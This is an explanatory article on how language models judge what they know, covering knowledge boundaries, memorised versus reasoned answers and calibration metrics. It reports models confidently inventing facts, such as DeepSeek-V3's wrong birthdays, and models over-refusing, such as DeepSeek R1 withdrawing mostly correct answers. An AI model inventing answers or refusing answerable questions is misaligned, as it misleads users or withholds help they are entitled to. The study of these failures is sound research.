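# Levels of self-knowledge in language models: memorised, understood and reasoned answers

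## What does it mean for a language model to know what it knows?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They answer many factual questions without looking anything up, and they often sound just as confident when they are wrong.

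Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. The term does not imply awareness or inner experience. A model has self-knowledge to the extent that it answers, or reports high confidence on, questions it would get right, and reports low confidence or declines to answer (abstention) on the rest. This may not be a single ability. Recalling a name differs from working through a problem, and a model could be good at judging whether it can do one but bad at judging whether it can do the other.

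### How a model holds facts, and what happens when it has none

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) suggests that a language model stores facts in its feed-forward layers, rather than in a list that anyone could read. The transformer, the usual design for language models, stacks attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer computes FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is a list of numbers representing the text so far, K and V are tables of parameters, and f is a simple function that can, for instance, set negative values to zero. Each row of K acts as a key, and the more closely x matches it, the more the corresponding row of V adds to the output. Roughly, the text "The capital of France is" matches keys whose values raise the probability of "Paris".

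This memory is finite. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. At those rates, a model with eight billion parameters holds between two and four gigabytes, far less than the text it trains on. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) therefore separates facts that were missing from the training text from facts that were in it but that the model did not retain. A fact with K equally likely values takes log₂K bits to store (about 8.5 for a birthday). If a model has B bits to store M such facts, and B/M is below log₂K, some errors are unavoidable even on facts in the training text.

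A language model runs the same computation whether or not it has learned the fact it is asked for. Every token still gets a probability, and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the most likely continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

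They also derive a lower bound on this kind of error. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. After the first stage of training, a model can be expected to invent answers for at least the share of such facts that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, that means inventing at least 20% of them. The bound applies to models whose probabilities track the text they learned from. Invention is still avoidable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Later training could teach a model to hold back, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know". Under that scheme, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

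### Four cases

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) sort what a model knows and doesn't know into four cases, using the language of known and unknown unknowns. The examples below are invented.

| Case | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The model has the knowledge and can use it | Asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" and reports high confidence |
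| Unknown known | The model has the knowledge but fails to bring it to bear | It can state that baking soda needs an acid, but cannot explain why pancakes made without buttermilk stayed flat |
| Known unknown | The model lacks the knowledge and recognises the lack | Asked when a village bakery opens, it replies that it does not have the opening hours |
| Unknown unknown | The model lacks the knowledge and does not recognise the lack | Asked the same thing, it makes up opening hours |

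They measure self-knowledge by the ratio of known unknowns to unknown unknowns. On its own, this ratio can overstate self-knowledge, because a model that refused every question would turn all its unknowns into known unknowns and score perfectly, while being useless as a judge of what it can do. Self-knowledge must also include recognising the questions that the model can answer, and their actual scoring does penalise needless refusals.

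### The knowledge boundary depends on the wording

The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a given model can answer correctly and those it cannot. It is hard to draw because models are sensitive to phrasing, so Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, define it over all the ways of asking for a piece of knowledge. They set a probability threshold above one half. Knowledge is "prompt-agnostic" if the model gives the correct answer a probability above the threshold under every wording, and "prompt-sensitive" if it does so under only some wordings. Both kinds count as inside the boundary. Knowledge is outside if the probability stays below the threshold under every wording.

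Nobody can try every wording of a question, so one algorithm adjusts the wording step by step to make the correct answer likelier, while keeping the meaning close to the original. On a standard set of facts, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2 got 34% right when asked with one randomly chosen wording. Counting a fact as known if any of the ready-made paraphrases worked raised the figure to 55%, and the search raised it to 71%. The search might put the answer into the question, so it was also run on false "facts", which the model should not be able to produce, and it succeeded on only 3.4% of them. How many of these facts the model counts as knowing therefore depends on how thoroughly the test searches for a wording that works.

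The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two boundaries. The outward boundary contains what a model gets right under every wording tested. The parametric boundary is wider and contains the knowledge in its parameters that at least one wording can bring out.

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and had it either complete the text or answer a question about it. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions, two in each direction (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played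 its first gig at the Boardwalk). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. But the pattern of failures is hard to explain as missing knowledge. When models could not produce the answer to a reversed question, they could usually pick it out of a list as well as they could for a direct question. The pattern is similar for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it directly recalled only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

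Smaller hints work too. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that, on English benchmarks with answers longer than one token, supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of errors. Random or incorrect first tokens did not help.

A model can be right to say "I don't know" even when the answer is stored in its parameters. Suppose a model declines to say which band first played at the Boardwalk, and would have got it wrong. The fact may well be in its parameters, but the model is still right about what it can answer, which is what self-knowledge requires. The right self-assessment can therefore change when the question is reworded or when the model gets room to reason first.

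### Unanswerable questions and unknown questions

An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as posed, perhaps because information is missing or no settled answer exists. "Are we alone in the universe?" is unanswerable for now. An unknown question has an answer, but the particular model does not have it. For example, "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" was an unknown question for DeepSeek-V3.

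A model can spot many unanswerable questions from the text alone. A question might mention the year 2050, or an arithmetic problem might leave out a quantity, and these clues are the same for every model. But the wording of a question about someone's birthday doesn't show whether a particular model has stored the date, so the model needs some information about itself to judge whether it can answer.

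Many tests nevertheless use unanswerable questions to draw conclusions about self-knowledge in general. SelfAware, which Yin and colleagues built to accompany their four cases, contains 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed nobody could answer. The team took its 2,337 answerable questions from sources that Wikipedia covers, reasoning that models had probably learned the answers. But GPT-4 correctly answered only about 43% of the answerable questions it was tested on, so a model would lose marks for honestly declining the ones it would have got wrong. Grading can also ignore the distinction between what nobody knows and what the model doesn't know. The instructions to the automatic judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) treat a reply that the answer is unknown and a reply that it is beyond the model's own knowledge as the same kind of abstention.

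In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well models recognise flawed questions and how well they recognise their own limits. They had 18 models either answer each question, label it as flawed or ambiguous, or label it as beyond their own ability. They then scored each model's use of the two labels from 0 to 100, rewarding correct use and penalising false alarms. On questions that depend on factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 at identifying flawed questions and 29 at identifying its own gaps. The small model Qwen3-8B, run without extended reasoning, scored 70 and 4. Not every model showed such a gap. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74 and 67, and on mathematical problems GPT-5 mini was much better at recognising its own limits than at recognising missing information. But a good score on one label does not guarantee a good score on the other.

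### Three levels of answer

Suppose a pharmacy sells a tablet named Zelvorin, whose label lists the ingredient matrolene. Matrolene slows a liver enzyme that clears certain other medicines from the blood. Pendaxil, also an invented drug, is one of those medicines.

If a model answers that the active ingredient of Zelvorin is matrolene, it must have stored the pairing, because nothing about the name "Zelvorin" points to matrolene. This is a memorised answer, which the model retrieves from training text and tends to get wrong when the wording changes.

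A model could also answer *What does matrolene do?* by repeating a sentence from a leaflet. It gives an understood answer if it can also correctly say whether a patient on matrolene will clear certain other medicines faster or slower. Because the model is applying the concept, it can still answer when the question is reworded.

Suppose a user asks a model whether it is safe to take Zelvorin with Pendaxil. If no text in the training data discusses the pair, the model has to build a reasoned answer from separate facts. Zelvorin contains matrolene, which slows the enzyme that clears Pendaxil, so Pendaxil may build up to a dangerous level.

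The levels follow the working definitions in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. It describes reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts, where both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. "Comprehension" has a more modest meaning here than in everyday use, covering any learned association that holds up under paraphrase, including fairly shallow ones. Passing a paraphrase test is therefore only a first sign that a model applies a concept.

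Training data can also change the level at which a model answers a question. If a web page warns against combining Zelvorin and Pendaxil, a model trained on that page can answer from memory whether the combination is safe. The level depends on how a particular model reaches its answer, so the question alone does not determine it. Telling the levels apart requires special tests.

Self-assessment differs at each level. For the ingredient, the model needs a sign that it can retrieve the name. For the effect, it needs to distinguish whether it can apply the concept or only repeat a sentence about it. The safety question is harder to judge in advance, because a model may have every fact it needs and still fail to combine them, or may skip a step without any sign of an error.

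### Monitoring and control

A model that invents an ingredient for Zelvorin may have had no signal that the fact was missing, or it may have had one and answered anyway. Psychologists describe this difference in terms of monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide human memory into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how the remembering is going. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by changing what it does, for example by ending a search. The "feeling of knowing" is a case of monitoring, because people can often judge whether they could recall an answer before they have recalled it. Control can go wrong even when people have every reason to use it. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students studied each item until they felt sure of recalling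 it, and then recalled 49% of the items.

Language models show the same separation in some settings. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chances of getting a problem right, both before and after attempting it. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but how much a model reasoned did not reliably correspond to its ratings. When they added an outside program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to decide when the model should try again, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% across three benchmarks. Extra attempts explain some of the gain, but making four attempts at every question and combining them reached only 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost.

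Other experiments do find evidence that a model's confidence controls whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models answerable multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Each model's confidence, measured earlier without that option, strongly predicted when it would abstain. The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it towards the high-confidence pattern made the model abstain less, and pushing it the other way made it abstain more. However, the researchers encouraged caution by telling the models that it was better to be safe than sorry, and they left out a fifth model because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

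Models seem to vary a lot in how far their control follows their monitoring. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was on average 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Several Gemini models kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Cacioli reads the Gemini pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but the behaviour alone is equally consistent with no monitoring at all.

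*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that ten small models gave, just before replying, to words that begin an answer and words that begin an "I don't know". The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later components countered it too weakly to reverse it. The models had a usable signal and did not act on it, at least for unanswerable questions, where the signal may reflect the wording more than the model's own knowledge.

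## How can memorised, understood and reasoned answers be told apart?

A correct answer looks the same whether a model remembered it, understood the concept behind it or worked it out. To tell these apart, researchers change the question or the conditions under which the model answers, then check whether the model still answers correctly.

### What marks each level

Nwadike and colleagues use the term memorisation only for near word-for-word retrieval. One of their examples, from a large multiple-choice exam for language models called MMLU, asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who had never seen the term could hardly work it out. The sign of a memorised answer is that the model gets the original question right but fails when it is reworded or reversed.

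Their example of comprehension, which produces an understood answer, is a question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. The options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". The model can pick the right option from the association between "people" and "populated areas" alone, without intermediate steps, and should still get it right if the question is reworded.

Reasoning requires intermediate steps. Nwadike and colleagues treat it as a search and write it as a chain of states, sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁), where fₜ is the step chosen in light of the previous state. The chain ends at the first state that meets a stopping condition. In their example, a model has to find the flaw in an argument about schooling. The argument is that a study found a special programme for children aged three to five improved their chances at school, so a similar programme for all children would improve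 theirs. The model has to test each option against this argument. The right option is that many of the children had already received some other education, which the investigators did not know. One mark of reasoning is that harder problems take more steps.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take while producing one token. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Nwadike and colleagues therefore look for evidence of reasoning in the written steps, although a short chain of reasoning may happen within the layers and leave no written trace.

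### Changing names, numbers or language

In one school problem, a 60-foot dolphin has 16 remoras attached, each 12 inches long. A quarter of them leave, and the student has to work out the combined length of the rest as a percentage of the dolphin's length. The answer is 20%. If the problem starts with 20 remoras instead, the answer is 25%. A model that still answers 20% is probably repeating a memorised solution.

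*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a controlled version of this test. The problems come from MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, and are limited to those a model can solve within ten attempts without writing any reasoning. Each problem has two variants, one with a single number changed and one reworded with the same meaning. The reworded variant is a control, because a model that fails both may never have been able to solve the original reliably.

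A correct answer to the changed problem shows that the model did not recite the old answer, but not that it searched for a solution, since it could have put the new numbers into a familiar template. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. For example, a model that answers 22% to the changed dolphin problem may have made an arithmetic mistake.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied the idea to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing all the names, dates and quantities, under rules that kept the story coherent. For instance, if a text gave numbers of dead and injured, the new numbers still had to add up to the new total. The models always received the text, so they did not need to know the facts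 in advance.

When the correct answer changed along with the text, all nine models did worse on the reasoning questions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers matched the answer to the original version, so the models were rarely reciting a memorised answer. Memory may still have helped them with the original texts, where a model that misread a passage could fall back on what it already knew about Apollo. All nine also did worse on questions that only required finding a stated fact, six of them significantly, so unfamiliar names and numbers may make a text harder to handle whatever the task. A drop after a perturbation therefore doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory.

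Accuracy also depends on how much of the text is changed. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered. A half-changed text contradicts what the model has memorised about the remaining real names, so it tests how the model handles conflicting information as well as whether it can reason.

Translating a question changes its wording but not the problem. If a model answers correctly in both English and Swahili, its answer probably does not depend on one remembered English sentence. It could still be a memorised fact that appeared in the training text in both languages. If the model fails in Swahili, it may just be bad at Swahili.

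### Comparing one-fact with multi-fact questions

Another test is to ask a model for each fact separately and then ask a question that combines them. To name the element with one more proton than nitrogen, for example, a model can recall that nitrogen has seven protons, add one, and recall that element eight is oxygen. If it gets both facts right but the combined question wrong, it probably failed at combining them. If it gets either fact wrong, a wrong answer to the combined question is weak evidence about its reasoning.

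The comparison needs a baseline that accounts for imperfect recall. A model that independently recalls each of three facts 90% of the time will recall all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³), so it will do worse on the combined question even if it always combines them correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the facts in the text, as in MemoReason, but they are then testing reasoning over a document rather than over the model's own knowledge.

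A correct answer to the combined question is weaker evidence than a failure, because many texts list oxygen right after nitrogen and a model may have learned that order without counting protons.

### Switching written reasoning on and off

If an answer has to be derived, a model should do better when it can write out its steps. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *SciKnowEval*, a set of about 70,000 science questions. They gave OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 a sample of questions that GPT-4o mini had got wrong. o1 improved significantly on calculation and reasoning, but only to a limited extent on remembering, understanding and applying scientific knowledge.

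Later experiments show that written reasoning can also help a model remember. Calderon and colleagues found that it improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. Each question concerned a single fact, so there was nothing complicated to derive. Their analysis showed that the improvement did not come mainly from the models producing more varied answers and so having more chances to be right. They think it more likely that reasoning helped the models find facts they had already stored than that the models inferred those facts from others.

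*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways in which reasoning helps a model recall facts. Extra tokens give the model more room for computation, whatever their content. Writing down related facts can also help the model recall the one it needs, much as naming a band's other venues might bring back the first one. But if the model invents any of these facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

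A gain from written reasoning does not show that the model derived its answer. The lack of a gain does not show that the model recalled it either, because any gain depends on what the model already does by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an instruction to think step by step improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by just over one percentage point on two sets of trivia questions. On a maths benchmark, the same instruction helped none of the four models, and three did worse. These models already reason through maths problems without being told to, so this result does not mean that maths needs no reasoning.

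A more direct test is to alter one of the written steps. If a model has written that 12 remoras remain, a researcher can change this to 15 and let the model continue. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if such changes reliably alter the final answer, the written steps probably contributed to it. If the answer stays the same, the steps may have had no effect on it. Nwadike and colleagues also recommend checking whether each step is correct, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

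### Checking the training data

The most obvious test of memorisation is to search the training text for the question. A match shows that the model could have memorised the answer, but not that it did, since models do not retain everything they are trained on. A simple search can also miss a paraphrase or a translation, so failing to find the question doesn't rule out memorisation. Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't run the search.

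Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. Neither has seen the next problem, but the first model may need to reason about it, while the second can follow a familiar pattern. They call the second model's advantage task contamination, and even a thorough search for the exact question would miss it. It can turn a reasoning test into a test of comprehension. Dataset contamination, where the test questions themselves (or close copies) are in the training text, can turn the same test into a test of memory.

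Inventing new material is often more practical than searching old material. Tighidet and colleagues checked Wikipedia and the web to confirm that their fictitious names did not exist, so no model could have memorised facts about them. But their questions followed familiar patterns, and new names don't prevent task contamination.

### Labelling the questions instead

All of these tests take work, and many researchers instead sort questions by the kind of thinking they seem to require. The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education, has six categories: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had three language models assign 38 types of task to these categories by majority vote, and did the same with other schemes, such as one that separates factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge. Agreement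 among the models was moderate, averaging 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

SciKnowEval has five levels: memory, comprehension, reasoning, discernment and application. Feng and colleagues took them from the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian text, and present them as an alternative to Bloom's taxonomy. Higher levels are not always harder, although Feng and colleagues call the levels progressive. In biology, GPT-4o correctly answered 99% of the comprehension-level questions on detailed understanding of textbook material, but only 34% of the memory-level questions on identifying protein properties. The discernment level mostly tests safety, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than harder thinking.

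SciKnowEval tests what models know. Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked at whether models can tell what they know. They had 12 models answer each question and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability to do the task and the effort it took. The table shows how well some of these ratings separated correct from wrong answers, pooled across all 12 models. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

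| Label | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.688 | 0.723 | Effort |
| Apply | 0.655 | 0.730 | Effort |
| Analyse | 0.647 | 0.718 | Effort |
| Evaluate | 0.735 | 0.600 | Ability (0.771) |
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | Ability (0.856) |

Effort was the best guide for most tasks that require reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better for recall. A plausible reason is that lengthy work on a maths problem suggests the answer is wrong, whereas a model can produce a wrong date with as little effort as a right one.

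The recall result comes from very few tasks. Only one task was labelled "remember", so Bhattacharyya and colleagues dropped that category, and their findings about recall come from groups like "factual knowledge", which has four tasks. One of these involves naming elements by atomic number, and another, AA-Omniscience, covers obscure facts that most of the main models usually got wrong. A rating could score well on the pooled questions just by being higher for the easy task than for the hard one. When they scored each task separately and allowed for accuracy, the AUROC was still 0.085 higher for factual tasks than for conceptual ones. Wrong answers therefore seem easier to spot in recall, but the difference is smaller than the one in the table.

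### The level depends on the model too

A deeper problem is that the labels belong to questions, but one model may remember what another has to work out, as with the warning about Zelvorin and Pendaxil. For Bloom's categories, *Beyond Confidence* set this difference aside by telling the labelling models to imagine a model that already has all the relevant knowledge and judge what it would still need to do. That is a reasonable way to describe a task, but it cannot show what a particular model did. The final labels put the question about nitrogen's neighbour under both mathematical reasoning and retrieval. They put AA-Omniscience under "evaluate", near the top of Bloom's taxonomy, although one of its questions asks in which year a philosopher introduced a phrase. The instructions counted judging one's own uncertainty as evaluation, and AA-Omniscience penalises bad guesses. This placement may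 partly explain why the "evaluate" row in the table looks so much like the one for factual knowledge.

Labels are still useful for choosing a varied set of questions. But researchers who claim that a model has self-knowledge about its reasoning need evidence that this model reasoned on those questions. No single test provides it. The evidence is fairly good if the model can supply the separate facts, adapts its answer when a number changes and gives a different answer when someone alters a written step. Even then, the conclusion is safer for a group of answers than for any one of them.

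### Two kinds of "level"

Papers on self-knowledge also use "level" to mean how much a model must do with its self-assessment. At successively harder levels, a model may have to judge a single answer, predict whether it can handle a task that combines several things it knows, or act on its judgement by declining or looking something up. The MIRROR benchmark's levels are of this kind. SciKnowEval's levels, like the questions about Zelvorin, get harder as they move from recall to reasoning.

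A model can do badly on the second ladder even when the questions are at the bottom of the first. In one experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline to answer. When Gemini 3 Flash had to answer every AA-Omniscience question, it got 43% of them wrong, but when it could decline, it did so less than 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 55% of the same questions, and 65% after first rating its confidence, effort and ability. Across all the hard tasks, the effort ratings Gemini gave before answering helped predict which questions it would get right, but it rarely used them to decide when to decline.

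## How is self-knowledge measured?

To measure self-knowledge, a researcher needs to know whether each of a model's answers is correct, and needs some sign of whether the model could tell. The sign can be a number the model states, a choice it makes or the probabilities it assigns to its own words. The researcher's choice of sign matters because different signs can give conflicting results, as Gemini 3 Flash's ratings and refusals did.

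### Drawing out a judgement

The usual method is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and asked for a letter, followed by the model's confidence "as a number from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain)". This measures post-answer confidence, while asking before the model attempts the question measures pre-answer confidence. Any chatbot can give such ratings, but models use few distinct values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values across a test that involved classifying sentences as positive or negative. More than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

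A yes/no question is simpler. For its knowledge-boundary test, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models answer expert-level questions and then asked them, "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" A model scores a point if it is right and replies yes, or is wrong and replies no. A model that got 80% of the questions wrong could therefore score 80% by always replying no. The wording is also slightly imprecise because it refers to the method, not the answer just given. A model that knows the method but makes an arithmetic mistake could truthfully reply yes and still lose the point.

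Another format adds an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) uses this format and reports accuracy on answerable questions separately from abstention on unanswerable ones. The model's choice reflects its decision about whether to answer as well as its estimate of whether it knows, and that decision depends on the instructions about guessing. If the model declines, the researcher doesn't see the answer it would have given, and has to ask again without the option to find out whether it was right to decline.

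The keep-or-withdraw choice in Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery avoids this problem, because the researcher can still grade every withdrawn answer. The researcher also asks the model whether it would bet on being correct.

Token probabilities don't depend on the model's own report. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, p(y | x) = Π p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its probability is 0.36. Long answers would nearly always get low probabilities, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which here is √0.36 = 0.6. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the result as a measure of fluency, which reflects the model's general habits of wording as well as the quality of the answer. Outsiders often can't get these probabilities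 for closed models.

Researchers can measure answer consistency from a model's answers alone. They ask the same question, say, 20 times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and count how often the answers agree in meaning. A model that is guessing tends to give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

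Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating these signals as interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

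### Calibration in a worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and measures how far each group's average confidence is from its accuracy. The formula is ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|, where N is the total number of answers and group m has nₘ answers, accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ. In the example, 71% of the seven answers at 90% confidence are correct, a gap of 0.19, and 33% of the three answers at 60% confidence are correct, a gap of 0.27. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.21, which means the stated confidence is on average 21 percentage points away from the accuracy, and it is too high in both groups.

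If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, its calibration error would be zero, because six of the ten are correct. But its confidence would not help a reader tell which six. Calibration error can also change with the number and width of the groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice.

The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, so they don't have to be grouped. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score in the example is (5 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.255, and most of it comes from the two wrong answers at 90%. A perfect score is 0. A model that stated 50% every time would give no information about which answers were correct and would score 0.25, slightly better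 than the ratings in the example.

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score rewards a model for stating the true probability of being correct on each question. But it reflects accuracy as well as self-knowledge. A model that is right on 95% of questions and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.05, close to the perfect score of 0, even though it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

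### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that are won, with a tie counting as half a win. In symbols, it is Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the confidence in the correct and wrong answers. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in ten pairs, lower in two and equal in twelve, so AUROC is (10 + 6)/24 = 0.67.

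*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROCs on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining still meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so it cannot detect overconfidence. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares two models that are both right 65% of the time, one always stating 65% confidence and the other always stating 99%. They have the same AUROC, but their calibration errors are 0 and 0.34.

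AUROC can also rise without any improvement in self-assessment. In the Atlas, Cacioli found that it rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for its successor, Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong, so it had mostly stopped making the errors that pulled the score down. Its confidence in the remaining wrong answers was only about three points lower. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80 and confidence in the errors that persisted fell by about eight points, which looks like better self-assessment.

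Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show that a confidence score can do well without responding to the answer. They simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. A score based only on difficulty had a calibration error of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical ratings. However, "difficulty" here means the simulated model's own chance of failing. A real model that could estimate this before every attempt would have considerable self-knowledge, even if it couldn't check its answers afterwards.

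### What meta-d′ adds

A model's right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart on some tasks than on others, so a difference in AUROC may reflect skill at the task rather than at self-assessment. Psychologists allow for this with the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Here d′ measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing, such as positive and negative sentences. It is the distance between the average evidence for each kind, in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio shows how much of the available information went into those ratings. A value of 1 means all of it, and 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers only as well as it could for someone with half the d′.

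In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three either-or tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio did not, so the AUROC differences mostly reflected how well the models did the tasks. The two measures can also give opposite rankings, as when Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on judging whether sentences were positive or negative.

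Meta-d′ requires a task with two alternatives, which rules out most factual questions, but an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied it to open-ended trivia. Cacioli later concluded that this forces the M-ratio close to 1 whatever the model does, and replaced the ratio with I(correct; confidence)/H(correct). This is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that is removed by knowing the confidence. In the ten-question example, the share is about 0.09. Four small models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia when their token probabilities were used as confidence.

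### Scoring the decision to abstain

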